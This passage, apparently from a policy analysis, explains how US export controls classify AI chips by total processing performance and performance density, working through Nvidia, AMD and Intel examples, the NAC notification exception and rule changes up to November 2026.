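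The L4, a small data-center card, has more transistors per square millimeter than the H100 but only a third of its performance density. Nvidia based the L4 on a graphics chip and used much of its area for functions that add little to TPP. A low performance density can therefore mean that a chip is old or that its designers had priorities other than TPP.

The L4 and the V100 have almost equal TPPs, yet the L4 is in the upper category and the V100 is in neither. The L4 is far more efficient, using up to 72 watts against the V100's 300. But the V100 reads its memory three times as fast, at 900 gigabytes a second against 300, and could well be faster at writing text with a language model that fits on both, so the rule's stricter treatment of the L4 is questionable. In *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) were surprised that the rule covered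 the L4, which they considered well below the level that even supporters of strict controls wanted to restrict.

A reasonable argument for treating the L4 more strictly is that efficient chips reduce the electricity, floor space and cooling costs of running a large amount of computing power. A thousand L4s can do about as much arithmetic as a thousand V100s while using a quarter of the power. But the rule covers even a single L4, and a buyer who needs only a few cards gains little from this efficiency.

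### Ways to lower the density

A manufacturer can reduce a chip's performance density by making the die larger without adding arithmetic units. For example, a chip that is a third of an A100, with a TPP of 1,664, needs a density below 3.2 to stay out of both the upper category and the notification tier. Its area must therefore be more than 520 square millimeters, almost twice the original 275.

A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds roughly 215 dies of the smaller size or 107 of the larger. With the 20 random defects in Rhodium Group's example, and assuming that each ruins a different die, about 195 of the smaller dies or 87 of the larger would work. Each working chip of the larger size therefore uses about 2.2 times as much of a wafer. If a wafer costs $10,000, the silicon for one working chip costs about $50 at the smaller size and $115 at the larger. That is a small expense for a product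 that might sell for thousands of dollars. The loss of output matters more when factories are full, since the same number of wafers yields fewer than half as many chips.

A chip with a higher TPP needs much more silicon to avoid both categories. If its TPP is just below 4,800, its density must be under 1.6, which requires an area of about 3,000 square millimeters. Chip-printing machines can expose only about 858 square millimeters at a time, so the manufacturer would have to join at least four dies in one package. At a TPP just below 2,400, the density cutoff is 3.2 and 750 square millimeters is enough, which fits on one die.

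Switching off part of an existing chip is simpler than designing a new one, and it lowers TPP without changing the area. Manufacturers already do this for other reasons. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the H100's die has 18,432 CUDA cores, but the products they studied use only 16,896 or 14,592. Leaving some cores unused lets Nvidia sell dies with defective ones. To take an H100 die out of both categories, Nvidia would have to bring its TPP below 2,400, about 15 percent of the H100's. Its density would then be about 2.9, which is low enough to pass the density test too.

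Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that the regulation accounted for blank silicon, and that Nvidia had no real way around the rule and would have to go back to something like the V100. The technical note suggests otherwise, because it counts all the area of a qualifying logic die, whether or not the circuits on it do anything. An entirely blank die might not qualify, but unused space on a working logic die counts. Nvidia soon showed that idle silicon counted when it designed the H20 around the H100's die.

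A designer can use the extra space for memory. Memory on a logic die counts toward the applicable area but adds nothing to TPP, so it lowers performance density while reducing the time the arithmetic units spend waiting for data. The designer can also attach faster external memory, which changes neither TPP nor performance density.

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, modeled a large range of chip designs that comply with the US limits and estimated how fast each would run a large language model. Compared with a baseline restricted chip, the optimized designs were 4 percent faster at prefill, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, and 27 percent faster at decoding, when it writes the answer token by token.

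A cap on TPP leaves little room to improve prefill, which is mostly arithmetic, but designers can still speed up decoding, which depends on memory bandwidth. These results come from simulated chips, and a 27 percent gain would not make a restricted design match an H100. Still, two chips with the same TPP and performance density can differ noticeably in how well they serve users.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding limits on particular architectural features. In their models, combining such limits with the existing measures narrowed the range of possible performance by a factor of up to 42.4, compared with using theoretical computing speed alone. They also suggest using architecture to separate gaming chips from data-center chips, a distinction that now depends on how a company designs and markets its product. Their approach would predict performance better, but the rule would be more complicated,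 and BIS would have to keep revising it as chip designs changed.

### When the density is undefined or unknown

A chip with only planar logic has no applicable die area, so the formula would divide by zero. The density cutoffs then cannot sensibly apply, leaving only the test of whether TPP reaches 4,800. This gap is probably harmless. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a planar 28-nanometer chip, did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 736. Its area was at most 331 square millimeters, so its density would be at least 2.2 if that area counted. A chip with a density of 2.2 on the largest printable die would have a TPP of about 1,900, and the rule would not restrict such a chip even if planar area counted.

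A slow chip can have a high performance density if its package mixes planar and non-planar dies, because TPP includes every processing unit on the chip but the applicable area includes only non-planar logic. If planar dies with a combined TPP of 1,600 shared a package with one non-planar die of 50 square millimeters, the density would be 32, higher than the H100's. The manufacturer would then need a license to export the chip.

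A more common problem is that outsiders do not know the die area. Manufacturers advertise speed but have little reason to publish die area. CSET analyzed more than 900 AI chip products and could not calculate performance density for some because it could not find their die areas. The company that designed the chip has the exact figure, but a reseller may have to rely on press reports or open a package and measure the die. A small error can change which requirement appears to apply. If someone measured a third of an A100 as 282 square millimeters instead of 275, they would calculate a density of 5.90, and the chip would appear to need only a notification.

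## How to tell whether a chip needs a license, a notification or neither

To classify a chip, an exporter needs to know its TPP, its performance density, and whether its maker designs or markets it for data centers. Classification then takes four steps.

1. Check that the product is an integrated circuit with at least one digital processing unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives examples, including graphics processors, neural processors, programmable chips and custom chips.
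2. If the maker neither designs nor markets the chip for data centers, look only at its TPP. Below 4,800, the chip is outside entry 3A090. From 4,800 upward, it can go to China after a notification.
3. If it is a data-center chip, find its TPP and density in the table below.
4. Check the destination and the buyer. An exporter normally needs no license to send even an H100 to a German company in Germany.

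For a data-center chip going to China, the outcomes are:

| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Neither | Neither | Notification | License |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Neither | Notification | Notification | License |
| 4,800 or more | License | License | License | License |

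The "License" cells make up 3A090.a and the "Notification" cells make up 3A090.b. In the legal text, unlike the table, the two categories overlap, because one half of 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to under 5.92, with no upper limit on TPP. AMD's MI250, with a TPP of about 5,800 and a density of about 4, fits both. CSET puts every data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the group that needs a regular license. That is surely the right reading, since otherwise a maker could avoid the license requirement for a very powerful chip by spreading it over more silicon.

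"Neither" only means that 3A090.a and 3A090.b do not apply. The chip may still need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license for many American goods. BIS can also impose a license requirement by letter, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately if it transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of its package, regardless of TPP.

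### The cutoffs in force in December 2026

The October 2023 cutoffs still apply, and BIS reprinted them unchanged in February 2025. Its January 2026 rule amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the regulations, but not part 774, which contains the control list. That rule's TPP threshold of 21,000 affects how BIS reviews applications to sell chips to China, but a chip below the threshold can still need a license.

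The November 2026 rule amended part 774, but neither the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) nor the list of changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) includes new cutoffs. The rule changed which destinations require a license. The February 2025 text requires a license to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS never enforced. The November rule removed that worldwide requirement and went back to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The destinations in a 2025 copy of the entry are therefore out of date, although its cutoffs are still correct.

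### What the cutoffs mean in die area

Dividing a chip's TPP by a density cutoff gives the area the chip must exceed to stay below that cutoff. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 811 square millimeters to keep its density below 5.92 and stay in the notification tier. One with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimeters to stay out of both the license and notification tiers. At exactly 2,400, the cutoff for staying out of both drops from 3.2 to 1.6, so the chip needs more than 1,500 square millimeters.

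The first two chips fit within the 858 square millimeters that standard lithography machines can print at once, but the third would need at least two dies. The table shows the result for several sizes, assuming that all the area counts:

| Applicable die area (mm²) | Neither | Notification | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | TPP under 1,600 | No such range | 1,600 or more |
| 400 | Under 1,600 | 1,600 to under 2,368 | 2,368 or more |
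| 600 | Under 1,920 | 1,920 to under 3,552 | 3,552 or more |
| 800 | Under 2,400 | 2,400 to under 4,736 | 4,736 or more |
| 1,600 (two dies of 800) | Under 2,560 | 2,560 to under 4,800 | 4,800 or more |

For a chip near the largest size that can be printed, density hardly matters, and the cutoffs work almost like plain TPP limits of 2,400 for notification and 4,800 for a license. The A100, at 826 square millimeters, would have been in the notification tier if Nvidia had made it 4 percent slower. Density matters much more for small chips. A chip below about 270 square millimeters has no notification tier, so it is unrestricted until its TPP reaches 1,600 and then needs a license.

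Adding a second large die doubles the silicon from 800 to 1,600 square millimeters but raises the highest unrestricted TPP by less than 7 percent, from just under 2,400 to just under 2,560. A company that wants to sell a fast unrestricted chip therefore has good reason to use one large die and keep its TPP just below 2,400.

The latest lithography machines, known as high-NA, may make even that harder, because they print finer details but expose only half the standard area, about 429 square millimeters. A single die of that size is unrestricted only if its TPP is below 1,600, and it needs a license if its TPP is about 2,540 or more.

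### Three Nvidia chips

Nvidia's L4, L40 and T4 are all data-center cards, and each has a different outcome for China:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 (2023) | 121 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | License |
| L40 (2022) | 181 | 2,896 | 608 | 4.8 | Notification |
| T4 (2018) | 65 | 1,040 | 545 | 1.9 | Neither |

The L4's datasheet lists 242 TFLOPS at 16 bits with sparsity, so its dense speed is half that. Its TPP is far below 4,800, but it needs a license because its performance density is above 5.92. With another 33 square millimeters of die area, it would have needed only a notification.

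The L40's datasheet lists speeds of 181 TFLOPS dense and 362 with sparsity. An exporter who used 362 by mistake would get a TPP of 5,792 and put the card in the upper category. The similarly named L40S does belong in that category. It uses the same die design, but Nvidia lists its dense 8-bit speed as 733 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,864.

The T4 came out before Nvidia introduced sparsity, so its listed speed needs no correction. Its 8-bit speed of 130 trillion operations a second gives the same TPP of 1,040. That is below 1,600, so the card would be unrestricted at any performance density.

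Like the V100, the L40 is controlled less strictly than the L4, even though it does about 50 percent more arithmetic per second and reads its memory almost three times as fast. A Chinese buyer choosing between one L4 and one L40 would normally prefer the L40.

### Chips for gaming and other uses

The same die design can have a different status when Nvidia sells it for gaming. The GeForce RTX 4070 Ti uses the same die design as the L4 but runs faster, with a TPP of about 2,570 and a performance density of about 8.7. A data-center card with those numbers would need a license, but the 4070 Ti needs neither a license nor a notification because Nvidia does not design or market it for data centers and its TPP is below 4,800.

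CSET reports that BIS and compliance lawyers check whether a chip has features specific to data centers, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and how its maker presents it in press releases and datasheets. Either can be enough to treat it as a data center chip, so removing the word "datacenter" from a brochure does not help if the hardware was plainly meant for data centers.

The RTX 4090 falls under 3A090.a because of its TPP, but it needs only a notification because it is a gaming card. The code alone therefore does not determine whether a chip needs a license or only a notification.

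### Servers and circuit boards

A server generally has the same status as the controlled chips inside it. Many products containing AI chips belong in other entries of the control list, for example because they encrypt data. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security covered these with a catch-all for any other listed item that reached the same performance. In 2023, it replaced the catch-all with new ".z" paragraphs in nine entries. An encrypting server with H100s might fall under 5A992.z, for example, and its exporter has to treat it as a controlled AI product.

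The exclusion for other uses also applies to computers that contain the excluded chips. An RTX 4070 Ti does not bring a desktop computer under these paragraphs, since the card itself is outside 3A090.

The rules are less clear for several weaker chips that share a circuit board. If the exporter rates each package separately, the board is unrestricted as long as every chip on it is. CSET instead says exporters should calculate TPP and density for the whole board, because it reads the regulations' very broad definition of an integrated circuit as including several packages attached to one printed circuit board.

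The difference could be large if a manufacturer put several T4 processors on one board. Two would have a combined TPP of 2,080 and still be unrestricted, because their density would remain 1.9. Three would reach 3,120 and need a notification, and five would reach 5,200 and need a license. Under the package-by-package reading, the manufacturer could use any number of them without needing either.

The wording does not fully settle whether packages are rated separately. In a note to the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the other classifications depend on a product containing a chip that reaches the limits, which favors rating packages separately. But the same sentence adds products that "otherwise" reach them, which leaves room for CSET's view. A manufacturer planning such a board would take a real risk by relying on the lenient reading without an answer from BIS.

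### What chip factories have to assume

A chip's designer knows its TPP, but the factory that makes it may not. BIS therefore requires chip factories, and the companies that package chips for them, to presume that an advanced logic chip is in 3A090.a and meant for data centers until they can show otherwise. The presumption covers chips made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors.

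In the February 2025 text, two main kinds of evidence overcome the presumption. An approved or authorized chip designer can vouch for the chip's TPP and performance density, or the factory or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. If the factory packages the chip itself, it must do so outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries.

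The factory can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die area by the highest transistor density its process allows. This usually overestimates the count, so a result below the limit is safe. If the estimate is above the limit, the factory can use design software to make a closer one.

A transistor count is easier to check than TPP but is a rough substitute. A third of an A100 would also pass both this test and the older guidance on designs with more than 50 billion transistors. An approved designer's statement is more informative but depends on the designer's honesty. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

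### General-purpose processors

Entry 3A090 does not expressly exempt central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, if they reach its cutoffs. BIS probably did not intend to restrict them, because it left them out of its examples of chips under 3A090 while naming them in a separate anti-terrorism entry that it updated at the same time. However, the examples follow the word "include", so the list may not be exhaustive.

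Some CPUs already appear to need a notification or a license, because CPU makers have added circuits for multiplying matrices. Running a model on the CPU avoids moving data to a separate AI chip and makes the software easier to write. When CSET analyzed more than 900 AI chip products, it found 13 of Intel's Xeon data-center CPUs that appeared to belong in the notification tier. Three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 seemed to need a full license. The D1 is less surprising because Tesla designed it to train AI models. It does 362 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 5,792.

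CPU makers rarely publish a speed in TOPS, so CSET usually calculates it from the hardware. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, for example, has 64 cores that can each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At 2.9 gigahertz, the highest speed all the cores can run at together, that comes to 380 trillion operations a second and a TPP of about 3,040. Its two dies measure about 1,526 square millimeters in total, so the density is 2.0 and the chip is in the notification tier.

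The result depends on which clock speed the exporter uses. At the guaranteed base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, the chip has a TPP of about 1,990 and a performance density of 1.3, so it is unrestricted. CSET uses the higher speed where the maker publishes it, which fits the instruction to calculate the theoretical maximum, but it asks BIS for specific guidance.

CSET expected more CPUs to cross the cutoffs over time, and Intel's Xeon 6980P does. Its 128 cores can run together at up to 3.2 gigahertz, so the same calculation gives a TPP of about 6,700. If BIS applies the entry to CPUs as written, the 6980P needs a license for China.

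Exempting CPUs would give China more computing power for running finished models, and Chinese companies could then move some of their scarce AI chips from that work to training. But CSET warns that restricting them could cost American companies sales and push Chinese buyers toward domestic CPUs. Intel got 27 percent of its revenue from China in 2023, though that figure covers all its products.

Intel could avoid much of that loss by switching off the matrix circuits in versions for China, and CSET expects American designers to do this quickly. On the 8592+, this would cut the TPP by a factor of eight, to about 380, while leaving the chip just as fast at most ordinary work. But it would not reassure Chinese customers who fear that the next rule will also cover the reduced version.

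## How the notification tier for mid-range chips works

The 2022 rule either let a chip be exported to China freely or required a license, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse. The 2023 rule added a notification tier for less powerful chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. BIS wanted to examine the risk of these chips before they shipped.

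The danger from a mid-range chip depends mostly on who buys it and how many they buy. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million. Nvidia's L40, which is in the notification tier, has a TPP of 2,896, so a buyer would need about 11,200 of them to match that total. In practice the buyer would need more, because the L40 has slower memory and slower links between chips. An animation studio that orders 50 L40s poses no such risk, even though its cards have the same TPP and performance density as the larger buyer's.

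The main contents of a notice to BIS are the chip's TPP and details that its specifications don't include: the exporter and the other parties, and the volume and value of the shipment (Export Compliance Daily, *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC*, 2024).

A BIS director told the White House budget office that the new exception would spare exporters unnecessary burdens and give BIS more oversight of sales to China (Albanese, 2023, *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*).

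### What the exception requires

License Exception NAC is in section 740.8 of the export regulations. It covers data-center chips in the lower category, such as the L40, and upper-category chips not meant for data centers, such as the RTX 4090, along with computers and other products containing them. For an eligible chip going to Macau or a country in group D:5, the exporter has to take these steps:

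1. Obtain a written purchase order. Commercial samples do not need one, but they still need a notice.
2. File the notice through BIS's online licensing system at least 25 calendar days before the first shipment. Later shipments under the same order need no further notice.
3. Wait while BIS reviews the notice with the other export control agencies.
4. Check BIS's tracking system on the 25th day after BIS registers the notice. It gives either a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in the electronic export filing, or a refusal.

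An exporter doesn't need an official classification of the chip first, but BIS says having one helps because its staff will already know the chip's performance.

The filing instructions in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance *License exceptions* narrow the exception further. A notice can name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and BIS returns notices that name more. A distributor cannot be a party. Each notice can cover at most six items, and BIS recommends a single model number.

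These limits suit a manufacturer that sells servers directly to one company, but not gaming cards, which mostly reach customers through distributors and shops. An ordinary retail sale of an RTX 4090 in China hardly fits the procedure, even though BIS titled this part of its 2023 rule "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities".

NAC cannot override the separate rules on dangerous uses and buyers, such as the Entity List, or embargoes such as the one on Russia. It also excludes military users and uses in every country it covers, which is more countries than BIS's ordinary rules on military buyers cover. A confirmation number does not protect an exporter who knows that the buyer plans a prohibited use.

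The 2023 exception did not require notice for most destinations in groups D:1 and D:4 outside the arms-embargoed group, or for transfers within China. A Chinese company that has received chips under NAC can therefore pass them to another company in China without telling BIS, provided that the new owner is not a military user or otherwise barred. As a result, BIS learns who the first buyer is but may not learn who ends up using the chips.

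### How a notice differs from a license

Exporters file a NAC notice on the same electronic form as a license application and mark it "NAC". The legal treatment is different, however:

| | NAC notice | License application under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The exporter describes the sale, with no stated presumption for or against it | For China, the exporter must overcome a presumption of denial |
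| Time limit | 25 calendar days | 90 days, unless BIS refers the case to the President |
| If no agency objects | The tracking system issues a confirmation number | BIS can issue the license |
| If the exporter hears nothing | The exporter has no number and should not ship | The exporter has no license and cannot ship |

The 90-day limit on license reviews comes from an executive order described in the Government Accountability Office's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024). Reviews usually end sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives an average of 62 days for all license applications in calendar year 2025. That average covers every kind of product, so it may be a poor guide to reviews of AI chips for China, but the rules at least set a shorter timeline for NAC.

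An exporter must notify BIS and receive a confirmation before using the exception. If the reviewing agencies don't respond in time, their silence leads to a confirmation, but the exporter still has to wait for it before shipping. BIS answered common questions in December 2023, and the lawyers McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, read the answers as a warning not to expect routine approval after 25 days. Albanese's memo had already called NAC a "prior notification and approval process", which describes it more accurately than its name does.

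A license applicant also has more protection if the agencies disagree. GAO explains that a disputed application can go up through a series of interagency committees and eventually to the President. Section 740.8 provided no such route for a disputed notice.

An exporter whose notice fails can still apply for a license. In 2023 this rarely helped, because the presumption of denial for China applied to both the lower and upper categories. A seller of L40s who failed to get a confirmation number therefore faced the same license policy as a seller of H100s.

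The January 2026 rule improved the seller's position because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now reviews applications case by case for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, subject to several conditions. One condition is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a mid-range chip made only for the Chinese market would not qualify.

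### What changed after 2023

The original text was unclear about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. One sentence applied the notice procedure to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, but a later paragraph required a notice only for shipments to those places. An exporter selling L40s to a Chinese company's office in another D:1 country could not be sure whether it had to file a notice.

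BIS settled this in April 2024 by splitting the exception in two. NAC now covers all sales that need a notice, including those to companies with such a headquarters or parent, "wherever located" (BIS, *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*). Sales that need no notice moved to a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). Exporters using ACA decide for themselves whether a sale qualifies and risk enforcement action if they are wrong.

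GAO describes ACA as available only for items not meant for data centers, which is probably a simplification. The 2023 text excluded a data-center chip only if it was also in the upper category, so an L40 qualified, and BIS presented the April 2024 rule as corrections and clarifications.

The worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made little difference to which data-center chips could go to China under NAC, because chips in the upper category had never been eligible. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025 (JD Supra, 2025), and BIS announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce the rule.

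The announcement left some exporters unsure whether they could sell freely to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and BIS later said they could not. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the license requirement for these buyers predates the Diffusion Rule and so remained in force. Exporters still needed a license unless an exception applied, and NAC could apply to eligible chips.

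The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including "a number of license exceptions", according to Morrison Foerster. NAC and ACA very probably survived because they are older than the Diffusion Rule, but an exporter should check the current text of section 740.8 before relying on either.

ACA matters more now that BIS has restored the license requirements for groups D:1 and D:4. It is less clear whether ACA covers exports to the five countries that BIS added in November (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), because the no-notice permission that became ACA applied to groups D:1 and D:4, and BIS added these five separately.

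The November rule also limits the use of either exception for data centers. It requires a license for chips, including those in the lower category, if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS put this requirement in part 744 of the regulations, and the 2023 text of NAC does not override new requirements in that part. Unless BIS has changed that restriction, an exporter with a confirmation number for a shipment of L40s to such a data center would still need a license.

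### How much exporters have used it

In the 2023 rule, BIS estimated that it would receive 3,000 NAC notices a year and that they would take a total of 950 hours to prepare, or 19 minutes each. The only public count seems to be in GAO's December 2024 report. BIS officials told GAO that they had received 66 NAC applications since the process began in October 2023. Even if all 66 arrived within 12 months, they would be about 2 percent of the annual estimate.

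Poor forecasting may explain some of the gap. BIS admitted in the same rule that its estimate of 1,700 license applications a year under the 2022 controls had also been too high. The number of notices also understates the number of shipments, because one notice can cover repeated deliveries under an order. Sixty-six notices could cover a few hundred sample cards or many thousands of chips.

The public record does not show whether the tier works more like a fast approval process or a ban. No figures for approvals or refusals appear to be public, and no seller seems to have identified a product that it shipped to China under NAC. The L40, the RTX 4090 and some of Intel's Xeon processors were eligible on their specifications, but that doesn't show that anyone sold them this way. BIS has the information, since every notice includes the quantity and value. It told commenters in 2023 that the law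 generally requires it to withhold certain kinds of information from license applications unless disclosure is in the national interest. However, publishing only the total numbers of approvals and refusals would show how the tier works in practice and reveal very little about any one company.

### Objections to the procedure

Sellers' main difficulty is predicting whether BIS will allow a sale. Section 740.8 identifies the buyers that NAC cannot serve, but it gives no standard for refusing an otherwise eligible sale. BIS says only that it will evaluate the risk to national security. A company negotiating to sell 5,000 L40s to a Chinese cloud provider does not know whether BIS would accept 500, or whether the buyer's other customers matter, and it must have the purchase order before it can find out. Companies complained to GAO that the chip controls as a whole were unclear and complex, according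 to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

BIS has good reason not to publish a fixed limit on quantity, because buyers could split their orders to stay below it, much as chip makers designed products to stay below the performance cutoffs. The review is also short, so a seller who is refused loses only weeks. But BIS could give more guidance without setting a limit, for example by publishing anonymized descriptions of sales it has approved or refused. This would help honest sellers plan and give little help to anyone trying to evade the rule.

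A more serious problem is that manufacturers can avoid the tier, as Nvidia did with the H20. MeriTalk reports more generally that companies redesigned chips to continue exporting. A slightly slower chip that a manufacturer can sell freely is usually a better business decision than a faster one that BIS may block after each new order. This may be much of the reason there were few notices, although the ban on distributors probably contributed.

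BIS created the tier to learn about mid-range sales in advance, but NAC gave it no notice of H20 sales, so BIS did not learn from the tier who was buying the chip or how many they bought. The tier can still have some effect when nobody uses it, because it pushes manufacturers to reduce performance, and it helped to hold down the H20's arithmetic speed.

In 2023, BIS asked for technical proposals that might address the risk from large quantities of chips more directly. It suggested exempting chips that can work together in small groups but cannot join a large training cluster. In its example, a product might contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links among them, but could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside the product in at least one direction. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify the others in their group. A buyer who ordered thousands of these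 chips could not combine them efficiently for training, so BIS would have less need to examine each order. It is hard to stop buyers from removing the limit once they have the chips, so BIS asked specifically for designs that would be difficult to circumvent.

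## How the 2023 cutoffs were set against the chips then on sale

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted TPP cutoffs of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600 and density cutoffs of 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6. In the rule, BIS explained what each category of chip was for, but not how it chose the numbers. It had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the revision, but the rule doesn't reproduce their advice. Readers have to infer the reasoning from the chips then on sale and from the numbers themselves.

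### The chips on either side of each line

The table lists the main data-center chips that a Chinese buyer might have considered in October 2023, including a few older ones. The TPP figures are based on the chipmakers' stated speeds for dense computation.

| Chip | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Outcome for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | License |
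| Intel Gaudi 2 (2022) | 6,920 | Not published | At least 8 | License |
| AMD MI250X (2021) | 6,128 | About 1,450 to 1,540 | About 4.0 to 4.2 | License |
| Nvidia L40S (2023) | 5,864 | 608 | 9.6 | License |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | License |
| AMD MI210 (2022) | 2,896 | About 725 to 770 | About 3.8 to 4.0 | Notification |
| Nvidia L40 (2022) | 2,896 | 608 | 4.8 | Notification |
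| Nvidia A30 (2021) | 2,640 | 826 | 3.20 | Notification |
| Nvidia A40 (2020) | 2,395 | 628 | 3.8 | Notification |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Neither |
| Nvidia A10 (2021) | 2,000 | 628 | 3.18 | Neither |
| Nvidia L4 (2023) | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | License |
| Nvidia T4 (2018) | 1,040 | 545 | 1.9 | Neither |

The die areas of the AMD chips are estimates. Even *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), which models the A100 and MI210 dies in detail, took some component sizes from annotated photographs. The density for Gaudi 2 is a minimum because it assumes the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print. Neither uncertainty changes a chip's category.

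Several chips are very close to a cutoff. The A100 is 4 percent above the total processing performance cutoff of 4,800 and 2 percent above the performance density cutoff of 5.92. The A40 is 0.2 percent below the total processing performance cutoff of 2,400, but it needs a notification anyway because of its density. The A10 is half a percent below the density cutoff of 3.2. If its die measured 624 square millimeters instead of 628, Nvidia would have to notify BIS before selling it to China.

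The A30, which uses the A100's die with about half of the arithmetic units switched off, has a performance density so close to the 3.2 cutoff that rounding decides which side it is on. Its density is 3.196 when calculated from Nvidia's 16-bit speed and 3.201 when calculated from the 4-bit speed. The difference has no legal effect, because the A30's TPP is above 2,400, and at that level a density of 1.6 is enough for a chip to be controlled.

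Seven of the chips in the table have a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. If BIS had only lowered the old threshold to 1,600, all seven would have needed a license. Under the actual rule, which also uses performance density, the L4 needs a license, four chips need a notification, and the V100 and A10 need neither. This supports CSET's view that BIS needed the density test to spare older chips.

The L4 is the only chip in the table that needs a license because of its density alone; every other chip in the license category also has a TPP above 4,800. The density test therefore had little effect on the products then on sale, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have intended it mainly for later ones. BIS described the density threshold in its press release as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

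### Where the numbers probably came from

Dividing the six cutoffs by 16 makes them simpler by converting them into dense 16-bit speeds. The right-hand column of the next table shows how far BIS could have moved each cutoff on its own without changing the category of any chip in the first table.

| Cutoff | Equivalent 16-bit speed | Range with the same outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 | 300 trillion operations a second | 2,897 to 6,128 |
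| TPP of 2,400 | 150 trillion | 2,001 to 2,640 |
| TPP of 1,600 | 100 trillion | Anything up to 1,936 |
| Density of 5.92 | 0.37 trillion per mm² | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| Density of 3.2 | 0.2 trillion per mm² | 3.19 to 3.8 |
| Density of 1.6 | 0.1 trillion per mm² | Anything up to 3.1 |

Five of the six are round numbers in these units. The exception, 0.37, almost certainly comes from the A100, which does 312 trillion operations a second on 826 square millimeters, or 0.378 trillion per square millimeter. Rounding that to the nearest hundredth gives 0.38 and a density cutoff of 6.08, slightly above the A100's 6.04. Rounding down gives 0.37, and 0.37 × 16 is exactly 5.92. This is an inference, but it is hard to think of another reason for choosing such an unusual number. Rhodium Group noticed at the time that 5.92 was just below the A100's density.

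The 4,800 cutoff dates from 2022 and was probably also based on the A100. The companion cutoff in that year's rule, 600 gigabytes a second, was exactly the A100's link speed, and the government had used the A100 as the benchmark in its August 2022 letter to Nvidia. At 16 bits, 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations a second, the nearest round number below the A100's 312 trillion.

The other four cutoffs are harder to attribute to particular chips. The TPP cutoffs of 2,400 and 1,600 are half and a third of the main threshold. BIS may have chosen a density of 3.2 to leave out the A10, since any cutoff below about 3.18 would have included it. But 3.2 is also 0.2 × 16, and BIS could easily have picked 0.2 as a round number between 0.1 and 0.37 without considering the A10. The 1.6 cutoff does not separate any chips in the table. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need over 1,500 square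 millimeters of logic to fall below it, and none of these chips has that much logic and so low a speed.

The ranges would be narrower with more products in the table. CSET checked more than 100 chips for its guide to the rule, and some of them may lie in the gaps. Still, the gaps suggest that the chips on sale in 2023 did not determine most of these cutoffs. BIS could have been stricter on future chips without restricting any more of the chips listed here.

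The 2,400 cutoff is the clearest case. BIS could have set it just above 2,000 without restricting the V100 or the A10. The fastest new chip that a company could sell freely on a single large die would then have been about a sixth slower, and Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, would have needed a notification. BIS gave no reason for choosing 2,400, though it may have had good ones, such as protecting products missing from the table or leaving a margin for slightly faster versions of old chips.

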